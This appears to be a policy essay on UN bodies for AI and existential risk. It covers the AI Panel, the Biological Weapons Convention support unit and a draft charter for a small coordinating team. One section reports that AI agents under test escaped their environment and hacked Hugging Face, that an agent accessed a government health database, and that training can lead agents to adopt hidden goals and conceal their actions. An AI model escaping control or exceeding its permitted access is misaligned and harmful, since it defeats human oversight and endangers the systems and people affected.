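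The Panel also has no right to test models or demand data from companies. It depends on existing UN resources and on donations, which the Assembly wants donors to make public. Disclosure is a useful precaution, since states waited a long time for the counter-terrorism office to publish its funding.

The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the Panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide, and that these are rarely tested to see whether they work. The Panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's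 *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Most governments would therefore need someone else to interpret a technical warning about a model.

The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how they have to balance governments' need for assessments that take account of politics with scientists' need for freedom from political influence. Not recommending policies probably protects the Panel, but somebody else then has to work out what a finding means for WHO or a disarmament conference.

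The first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The summary's recurring themes were capacity, human rights, children, cooperation and the gaps between countries. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, some participants welcomed the Dialogue as a real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. They also noticed that the Panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027. The Assembly may decide the future of both in the session that begins that September.

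At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop an AI risk framework with independent oversight "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By its close, the summit had called on states only to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for a framework.

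### Three days and seventeen months

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The Panel published its first brief, which covered this incident, on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended.

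The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sets out three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel found all three in this case. It blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

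Ten weeks is fast for the UN, and the Panel managed it because it already existed, could choose its own subject and did not need anyone to approve the text. Creating the Panel took far longer. On 22 September 2024, states agreed to have a panel, and by 12 May 2025 negotiators were on their fifth reading of a draft, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The members first met on 3 March 2026, more than 17 months after the decision, and their first report took another four months.

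The delay matters because AI changes quickly. Tanner and colleagues report the Panel's estimate that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow 8 to 38 times over the 21 months between the original decision and the first report, and by roughly 25% to 50% over the ten weeks between the attack and the brief. If states wait for a new risk to become obvious before they create a body, most of the change will have happened before the body first meets.

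Only the companies involved, and perhaps their governments, could have acted in time to stop a three-day attack; even a standing body could not have. The UN can help before an attack by settling who should notify whom, and afterwards by making sure that other countries learn from what happened.

### Why governments went around the UN

On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Two days earlier, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

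The United States and China had a practical reason to deal with each other directly. By the Panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. An agreement between the two therefore covers about 90% of that computing power, and no third country can delay it.

The US–China channel also leaves out most of the countries that could be harmed. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is not part of the channel. If the agent had entered the systems of a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens, neighbouring countries would also have wanted to know, but a bilateral channel gives them no right to be told.

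Governments are also forming larger groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will probably host in Shanghai. The United States leads a group of 24 signatories on chip and AI supply chains. A UN coordinator for AI would have to work with UN agencies and with rival organisations that it has no authority over.

### Three proposals

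Two years before the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight jobs that international institutions might do, from safety research to control of computing power. They grouped the jobs into four models:

- a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, like the climate panel
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and perhaps check compliance, like the IAEA or the civil aviation agency
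- a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access, like the vaccine alliance Gavi
- an AI Safety Project to pool researchers and computing power, like the physics laboratory CERN

The Panel now does much of the work that the paper, which Bengio co-wrote, proposed for the commission. The UN has nothing like the governance organisation, which the paper predicted would struggle to attract members and keep its standards up to date. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. This gave them useful knowledge of the technology, but also an interest in how it is regulated.

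All four institutions would deal only with AI, so together they could easily become a silo. They could also work against one another, because the collaborative would spread capable systems that the governance organisation might want to restrict. Ho and colleagues recognise the problem of dual-use technology. They leave open whether existing organisations could take on the jobs, a choice that heavily affects the risk of a silo.

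Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose two steps. The UN would first set up a mechanism to align the agendas of the bodies already working on AI, with the Global Digital Compact as the common platform. It might later build a stronger platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. This platform could set standards and oversee how states apply them, and could eventually be based on treaties. Routine risks would go to technical experts, sector-specific risks to the organisations for that sector, and the most sensitive risks to senior political leaders.

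The mechanism would create little danger of a silo because it has no programmes to defend. The later platform would be more like the counter-terrorism office, which also began by coordinating others and then acquired work of its own. The report says sector organisations should take part, but the four UN bodies whose roles it describes do not include WHO or a disarmament body. American officials would probably object to the plan because it puts the UN at the centre and criticises export controls, and because many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes.

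AI companies' safety policies set out what would make them hold back a model, but Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that these policies are "siloed by hazard category" and mostly do not cover what happens if prevention fails. One of Mengesha's examples, a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biosafety controls, falls between the usual categories of cyber risk and biological risk.

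Mengesha proposes a registry of scenarios, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises.

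Part of the supporting evidence comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they did not know how close it was. The registry would show participants how others intend to respond, but not how close the disaster is, so it addresses only some of this uncertainty. Mengesha also admits that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out, and that having a plan could make people complacent.

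The registry is the least likely of the three proposals to create a silo, because organisations outside AI would file plans and keep responsibility for them. It is also the cheapest to try. Mengesha considers global coordination unrealistic for now and would start with single countries, pairs of countries or particular sectors. A UN team could still use the method by asking WHO, FAO and others to file plans for a few scenarios that involve several of them.

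### When AI makes a biological attack easier

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it would make a biological attack much easier for someone with little training. The developer can delay the model, restrict who uses it, and tell its own government. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, but no health agency. No UN body can require the developer or the government to pass the finding on.

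| Who | How the warning might arrive | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Perhaps only when people fall ill, since a test result may not count as an event that states must report | Revise plans, alert health ministries, prepare laboratories |
| Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention | A government raises it at a meeting | Discuss it, with a tiny support unit and no inspections |
| AI Panel | A company publishes it, or a scientist tells a member | Write a brief, but not recommend action or examine a military programme |
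| Security Council | A state or the Secretary-General raises it | Order measures, unless a permanent member vetoes them |

The Council has at least begun to discuss the subject. In September 2026 it held what the NYU Center on International Cooperation calls its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued there that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. If other members accept that, a warning of this kind falls within the Council's remit.

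The harder problem is that no single body has enough information to tell how much the danger has grown. Suppose 1,000 people in the world could carry out such an attack, and one in 10,000 of them would try in a given year. There would be one attempt every ten years on average. If AI raises the number who could do it to 10,000, and the newcomers are equally likely to try, there would be one attempt a year, and a health plan designed for one a decade would be far too small. AI specialists can estimate how many more people could carry out an attack, police forces know most about how many would try, and WHO can estimate how many people would die, but nobody is responsible for combining these estimates.

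A body for all existential risks could do that without seeing any dangerous details, because it would need to know only that the number of capable people had risen about tenfold. It could then ask WHO whether its plans still make sense, and ask the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention whether they would help a country before the Security Council had ruled on the cause. Six months later, it could check what had changed. The Secretary-General's scientific board could do some of this, but it does not routinely check what agencies do after reading its briefs.

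A direct agreement between the Panel and WHO might work just as well in this case, and it would be simpler. A general body becomes worthwhile if many pairs of hazards need this kind of coordination. The eight hazards on Rhodes and Kemp's list form 28 possible pairs, while a central team would need only eight links, one for each hazard. Most pairs, such as AI and volcanoes, will never matter because the two hazards have little to do with each other. If only three or four pairs matter, separate agreements would be cheaper.

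### An AI body first, or a general one

Supporters of a separate AI body can point to how fast the technology is developing and how few people understand it. They also have political attention now, which they could use at the Dialogue and the Assembly's review in 2027. A general team of a few people could not evaluate frontier models or investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It would also lack the resources to become a second AI Panel.

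The case for a general body is based on what the AI bodies do not cover. However expert their members are on AI, they cannot change a health plan. A stronger AI body would probably have the same gap, and it might also continue to exclude military uses, since states accepted the Panel on those terms. More attention to AI would not help with this, and could make it harder to get other risks considered. In September Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", a list that omits nuclear war and pandemics.

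The two kinds of body would do different work, so states don't have to finish one before they start the other. The quickest way to strengthen the UN's work on AI is to build on the Panel, which has shown that it can assess an incident within weeks. Incident reports and comparable tests of models need specialists, most of whom will stay in companies and national institutes. A general team should leave that work to them and work on the questions their findings raise for everyone else. The team would also have to turn down money for AI projects, which donors are likely to offer sooner than money for volcanoes or failed harvests.

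## A charter for a small coordinating body

A charter for a small hosted team needs rules that hold even when a donor, the host or a member agency would rather ignore them. The draft in the table is an illustration, and no government or agency has proposed it.

| Clause | Illustrative text | Failure it guards against | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The team defines existential risk, pools knowledge about it, advises agencies and helps them rehearse. It does not run crisis responses, verify arms treaties or hold state secrets. Every agency keeps its existing duties. | The team takes on ever more work, or agencies leave their work to it | The nuclear-effects panel, which studies consequences |
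| Host | UNDRR employs the staff but cannot reassign them. The team's head may write directly to the Secretary-General. | Ordinary disasters absorb the team | The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, inside the UN disarmament office |
| Governing group | Nine agencies and three outside members approve the work plan by a two-thirds vote. They cannot edit findings. | One member blocks everything | UN-Water, which its participating agencies direct |
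| Staff | Four permanent staff, and three whom agencies lend for two years | The team lacks either contacts or independence | The list of staff on loan planned for the Emergency Platform |
| Money | No donor pays more than a quarter of the core budget. Project money goes to agencies through a fund that someone else runs. | A patron reshapes the team | The influenza fund |
| Field programmes | None, even if a donor offers the full cost | The team competes with the agencies it advises | The asteroid network |
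| Sunset clause | The team closes after five years unless the governing group renews it by the end of the fourth | The team continues out of habit | The same support unit, whose current mandate ends in 2027 |
| Outside review | An evaluator with no stake in the team publishes a review during the fourth year | The team grades itself | The internal auditors' evaluation of the counter-terrorism office |

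The nine agencies could be WHO, FAO, the World Food Programme, the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP, OCHA and the UN's offices for disarmament, outer space and digital technologies. UNDRR would attend as host, without a vote.

### The danger of being too small

Seven staff is a guess, but the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit is a good reason not to go much lower. The convention does not provide for institutional support, so states had to create the unit separately at a review conference in 2006. UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007) describes its launch in August 2007, with three professional officers and funding from the convention's members.

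The unit has barely grown since. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), states renewed its mandate for 2023 to 2027 and added one full-time post for those years only, which would bring the original three to four. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that five of the unit's officers served at the convention's annual meeting in December 2025. The fifth may hold a donor-funded post, since UNODA's vacancy notice *Political Affairs Officer* describes a donor-funded job that reports to the unit. Even with five officers, the unit has about one-hundredth of the staff that Rhodes and Kemp counted at the chemical weapons organisation.

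Meetings take up much of the officers' time. States set aside 18 days a year for formal meetings between 2023 and 2026, and the unit must prepare and serve them. It also runs a sponsorship programme for delegates from developing countries and tracks which states have yet to join the convention. That leaves little time for science. Rhodes and Kemp found that the convention had extremely limited capacity to review new technology, and that academies and research institutions filled some of the gap without the legitimacy of a formal process. In August 2026 the unit and the UN's disarmament research institute were still discussing how to design a lasting source of scientific advice (UNIDIR, 2026).

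States are now negotiating a larger role for the unit. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, follows the talks. In February, CBW Events reported that delegates had agreed on the paragraph on expanding the unit but left the number of new staff blank. Agreeing on that number will be much harder, because it determines what their governments pay.

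A team of seven that lost one person would lose a seventh of its capacity until the UN filled the post, compared with a third for a team of three. It would also allow two people to work on food, two to keep in touch with agencies and prepare exercises, one to compare estimates, one to handle administration and one to lead. At an assumed $250,000 a post, the team would cost $1.75 million a year, somewhat less than the approved budget of the Secretary-General's scientific board. The governing group should hold only two one-day meetings a year, to protect the staff's time.

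### What the team may and may not do

States could write the mandate as a goal, a list of hazards or a list of tasks. A goal such as "reduce existential risk" would justify almost any activity, as happened with disaster reduction. With a list of hazards, states would have to negotiate which ones to include. A list of tasks is the safest choice, because people can check whether a proposed activity is on it, and an expert panel can apply the tests that determine which hazards qualify.

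The exclusions make the team easier for nuclear-armed states to accept but less useful, because preventing a nuclear war would do far more good than feeding the survivors. The charter could let the team publish evidence on how a war might start, while leaving treaty verification to the bodies that already do it. Some governments would object even to that, and any state that disliked a study could claim that the study fell outside the mandate. The governing group should settle such disputes by vote, so that one government's complaint can't stop the work.

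### The host and the governing group

A team in the Secretary-General's own office would have better access to him, but his successor could close it. A host outside the UN would offer more protection from UN politics. In 2001 the members of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines asked the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, which already specialised in mines, to set up their support unit (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit, *Activities, functioning, and finances of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, 2025). No institution outside the UN has a comparable position across existential risks, and an outside team would find it harder to get into agencies' planning meetings. UNDRR remains the better host, provided that the team's direct access to the Secretary-General is guaranteed in writing.

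Governments might expect to run the team themselves, but the biological weapons meetings are a warning that disputes over procedure could get in the way. States submitted 44 working papers for the three-day annual meeting in December 2025, but delegates could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the meeting ended on its first day. CBW Events traces the dispute to Russian objections over how observers may take part. These objections had already reduced the annual meetings since 2022 to formalities, so states had not properly discussed the support unit's annual reports.

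A two-thirds vote among agencies would prevent that kind of deadlock, but FAO and WHO, for example, might go easy on each other's plans in the hope of the same treatment. The three outside members could object in public but could not outvote the nine agencies, so the ban on editing findings is the stronger safeguard. Governments could question the team at an open annual briefing but could not stop its work.

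### Permanent staff and staff on loan

An official on loan from FAO would know which managers decide on food reserves and how to reach them, but might hesitate to write that FAO's plan is inadequate, because FAO will decide the official's next job. Permanent staff can be more critical, but their contacts go out of date and they have a personal interest in keeping the team in existence.

The charter could deal with part of this by having the team's head appraise staff on loan and a colleague from another agency approve any recommendation to an official's own employer. Agencies would also have to promise in writing that officials can return to a post of the same grade. Agencies short of money may still offer whoever they can most easily spare, so the team's head should be able to refuse a candidate, even if that leaves a post empty for some months.

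Everyone should also declare conflicts of interest. In August 2026, delegates to the biological weapons talks discussed what to do about a scientific adviser who fails to declare one. They did not settle whether the state that nominated the adviser should share the blame. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, thinks experts take declarations seriously because a false or incomplete one could harm their reputations and put future roles and funding at risk. That deterrent is weaker for an official on loan whose employer benefits from the conflict, so the charter should let the head end the loan early.

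### Money, and the pressure to run projects

Assessed contributions would be the steadiest source of money, but the team would need approval from the budget committee that declined to fund an envoy for future generations. The contributions can also arrive late. The biological weapons convention relies on them, and its members have had to set up a reserve of donations to cover gaps. The United Nations gives staff contracts for the convention's support unit priority in that reserve.

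Donations are faster to arrange but easier to lose. In the first nine months of 2025, 15 member states contributed to the mine-ban unit (United Nations, 2025). A body with that many donors can survive the loss of one. Under the quarter limit, losing its largest donor would cost the existential risk team at most $437,500 a year, or fewer than two of its seven posts. A reserve worth six months of salaries would give it time to find a replacement. However, the limit also means that the team needs at least four donors before it can open.

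The support unit's rules on donations are worth copying. Any donation must be public, appear in the unit's annual report and pay only for tasks in its mandate. But a loose mandate can still allow projects. In May 2026 the unit and a partner institute offered scientists from developing countries a five-day laboratory course in Trieste, with support from Norway, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Strengthening Biosecurity*. The course taught participants to detect pathogens and may have been very useful. Such courses also tend to grow, because scientists want places and donors can see what they paid for.

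The charter therefore has to define "field programme". A workable definition is any activity that mainly benefits one country, trains individuals for a national job or needs staff outside the host's headquarters. The team could still organise an exercise for several agencies, but an agency would have to run a course like the one in Trieste. This rule would make it harder to win support from poorer countries, which often back a body because it offers training.

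### An end date and an outside review

A sunset clause limits growth, but it pushes a body with a long-term purpose to plan for the short term. If hiring takes nine months and staff spend the last year looking for other jobs, a three-year team gets 15 months of full work (42% of its term), a five-year team gets 39 months (65%), and a ten-year team gets 99 months (about 83%). Extending the term from three years to five therefore raises the share of full work a great deal, while extending it to ten raises the share by less and gives up much of the limit on growth. If the governing group decides on renewal a year before the end, staff who know that the team will continue have less reason to leave.

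The voting rule matters as much as the date. The Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences decide by consensus, so a single state could in principle cause the support unit's mandate to lapse in 2027. The UN's counter-terrorism office, which continues unless members agree to close it, kept growing through repeated reviews. The illustrative charter requires two-thirds of members, or eight of the 12, to vote for renewal. If members decide to close the team, UNDRR would take over its records, contacts and unfinished work within six months.

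States are supposed to evaluate the biological weapons unit at the 2027 conference. They may do it well, but they will have much else to negotiate. An outside evaluator could do the work beforehand and publish it whether or not the members agree. Three percent of the five-year budget, about $260,000, would be enough to interview agency staff and compare their plans with the baseline. But a review in the fourth year can only judge early results, so it will favour quick recommendations over ones that take a decade to carry out. The evaluator should report separately on work that is unfinished but on schedule.

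### The charter in the politics of 2026

The most immediate obstacles are UN80 and UNDRR's shortage of money. A proposal for new posts would go to managers who may have to cut existing ones. The team's funding would have to come on top of what donors already give UNDRR. Even then, nobody can prove that a donor would not otherwise have given the same sum to flood warnings.

American participation is also uncertain. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, but its delegates were still negotiating on biological weapons in August 2026. The team should therefore not make cooperation depend on membership in any one agency. If American scientists can no longer work easily through WHO, they may still be willing to share data on asteroids or volcanoes.

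The same talks show how quickly funding can become a political issue. The United States objected to letting a planned trust fund accept money from sources other than the convention's member states. The Netherlands replied that if the European Union could not contribute, it probably would not contribute either. CBW Events described the American position as an apparent change in national policy. A team on existential risk would face a sharper dispute, because many of its most likely donors are private foundations.

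Poorer states reasonably fear that richer ones will spend on remote catastrophes instead of development. IRDR's *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), a draft from an international research programme on disasters, finds limited or no progress on four of the framework's seven global targets, including the one on international cooperation. A government still waiting for help with floods may see little reason to welcome a study of super-eruptions.

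The biological weapons negotiators have tried to address this concern by pairing a mechanism for scientific advice with one for practical assistance, and they reordered paragraphs so that the two texts would match. But India pointed out that, in seeking consensus, negotiators had replaced the assessed contributions originally planned for the assistance fund with voluntary ones. Poorer states could therefore end up with a firm commitment on scientific advice but no guarantee of assistance.

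The charter's pooled fund has the same weakness. One remedy would be to launch the team only after donors have paid in an agreed first sum, with most of it reserved for agencies' work in low-income countries. That would make the promise believable but delay the start. The team should also write short papers and avoid parallel meetings, because some delegations in Geneva usually have only one person available and told Guthrie privately that they couldn't follow all the small groups working at once.

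### Four routes to creation

| Route | Who has to agree | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of states, and the budget committee for assessed money | A public mandate and the widest legitimacy | States can add tasks or exclude subjects during negotiation |
| The Secretary-General acts alone | The Secretary-General, UNDRR and donors | A quick start | A successor can close it, and specialised agencies can ignore it |
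| A coalition outside the UN | The states that join | Frank planning among governments that trust one another | The states left out may distrust the results |
| The successor to the Sendai Framework | Nearly all states, in practice | A clear basis for UNDRR to plan for global harvest failure | It comes late, and any text will be general |

A vote in the General Assembly can overcome opposition. States created the nuclear-effects panel against the votes of three nuclear-armed states, and it met about nine months later. Where every state must agree, the work takes longer, and disagreement over a few paragraphs can block the whole agreement. The biological weapons talks had 60 working days over four years, and only five remained after the August 2026 session. By then delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, but the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 review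 conference warned that without a final agreement, the process "risks imploding".

The Secretary-General can avoid a vote by asking UNDRR to host a team and inviting donors to pay for it. WHO and FAO would still have to agree to respond to its recommendations. The Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 may want to show results early, but the team would be vulnerable when that person leaves, so it would eventually need support from states as well.

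A coalition could take on work that governments will not do with every other country present. The Global Priorities Project notes that thorough joint pandemic planning may require countries to reveal what their biosecurity systems can do, which may only be possible among governments with deep strategic trust. It thinks that regional groups such as the European Union are often easier to start with, but that a globally owned framework is likely to be more valuable in the long run. A coalition is therefore suitable for testing an exercise, but not for deciding how scarce food should cross borders.

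The Sendai Framework ends in 2030. IRDR expects governments to begin negotiating its successor in 2027 and says any new framework will need broad political consensus. The Global Priorities Project pointed out that the current framework is meant to cover both small and large disasters but does not discuss existential risks. Ordinary disasters will still dominate the talks. UNDRR's *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2025), which summarises a report by the Secretary-General, notes that disaster mortality has halved while economic losses keep rising and finance remains inadequate.

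Supporters of the team could ask for one sentence in the new framework that commits states and UN bodies to prepare for a disaster that cuts food production on several continents at once. Governments could accept it without agreeing on what "existential" means. The framework would probably remain non-binding, so the sentence would create no posts, but it would remove the doubt about whether UNDRR may work on the problem.

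These routes can follow one another. The new Secretary-General could start the team in 2027 with voluntary contributions, and the team could finish a first study of food supply during the framework talks. States could then use the framework to confirm UNDRR's role. Once the outside review is available, they could consider a General Assembly resolution and perhaps assessed funding for the permanent posts. A five-year term starting in 2027 would run until 2032, past the change of framework.

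### Testing the charter on a loss of sunlight

In this illustrative test, a nuclear war, a super-eruption or a large asteroid darkens the sky, and the world loses a third of its harvest in each of the next three years.

The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and prevents farming for four to five years. It also cites models in which a regional war with 100 weapons puts two billion people at risk of starvation, but warns that this estimate may be pessimistic and that the climate effects are very uncertain.

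In the illustrative case, the missing harvests add up to one year's production. If the world's stores hold a quarter of a year's harvest and people can use all of it, the remaining gap is three-quarters of a year's harvest over three years, so people and livestock would have 25% less than usual each year. Whether that causes mass starvation depends on how much grain farmers stop feeding to animals, how quickly they can change crops and whether countries keep trading.

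| Step | Dedicated office | Hosted team | Shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining | The office writes the scenario and consults FAO and the World Meteorological Organization | The team drafts one scenario with those two agencies and the disarmament and outer space offices; the governing group approves it as a work-plan item | FAO, the outer space office and the nuclear-effects panel each choose their own scenario |
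| Pooling | The office builds its own crop model and database | The panel estimates soot, the World Meteorological Organization cooling, FAO crop losses and WHO the effects of hunger; the team makes their figures compatible | The same studies may exist, but nobody has to make them fit together |
| Advising | The office publishes a world food plan and asks FAO and the World Food Programme to adopt it | The team asks FAO to write the plan, the World Food Programme to plan deliveries and OCHA to settle who leads, with replies due in 90 days | Each agency acts if its own members ask |

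The main danger at the defining stage is that agencies plan for different events. If FAO assumes one bad harvest and the World Food Programme assumes three, their plans will not work together, even if each is sound on its own. The dedicated office and the hosted team can both prevent this. Under shared responsibility, the mismatch would remain unless somebody noticed it and had time to fix it.

The dedicated office might do best at pooling, because its own modellers could answer new questions within days, while the hosted team would have to wait for FAO or the World Meteorological Organization to find time. But FAO's staff would find it harder to dismiss the hosted team's results, because they would have produced the figures themselves.

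The hosted team would leave the plan with FAO, which should help most with the advice because FAO already advises agriculture ministries. If a dedicated office held the plan, FAO could treat it as the office's responsibility, and the office would have no food, ships or farm advisers to carry it out. But if FAO said it had no money, the hosted team could only report the refusal, ask the governing group to raise it with donors and suggest the task to the pooled fund.

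Shared responsibility could work as well as the hosted team if FAO volunteered to lead and paid someone to do it. The test also favours a cross-agency body, because it concerns a consequence that several hazards could cause. If the test were about an engineered pathogen instead, WHO would have a much stronger claim to lead.

Rhodes and Kemp are right that the cooling would have much the same effects whichever of the three disasters caused it, so the team would need only one plan for growing and rationing food. But it would need a separate transport plan for each disaster. Astronomers might give years of warning of an asteroid, enough time to build up stores. A nuclear war could begin with almost no warning and destroy ports, while the governments that control much of the world's grain were fighting one another.

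Funding would also have to be arranged in advance. The Global Priorities Project recounts that during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, significant international funds did not arrive until October 2014, when cases had already risen tenfold since July. Donors could agree beforehand to release funds when forecasts show a harvest loss of a given size. Insurance would be a poor substitute, since insurers can cover a drought in one region with premiums from others, but a global harvest failure would produce claims everywhere at once.

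The charter helps least with emergency food reserves. The Global Priorities Project considered international agreements on the size and location of emergency stockpiles, but did not include them in its final recommendations. The coordinating body's team could calculate how much grain each region would need and ask FAO to propose an agreement. Governments would still have to buy the grain, store it for a disaster that may never come, and keep exporting food when their own voters were short of it.
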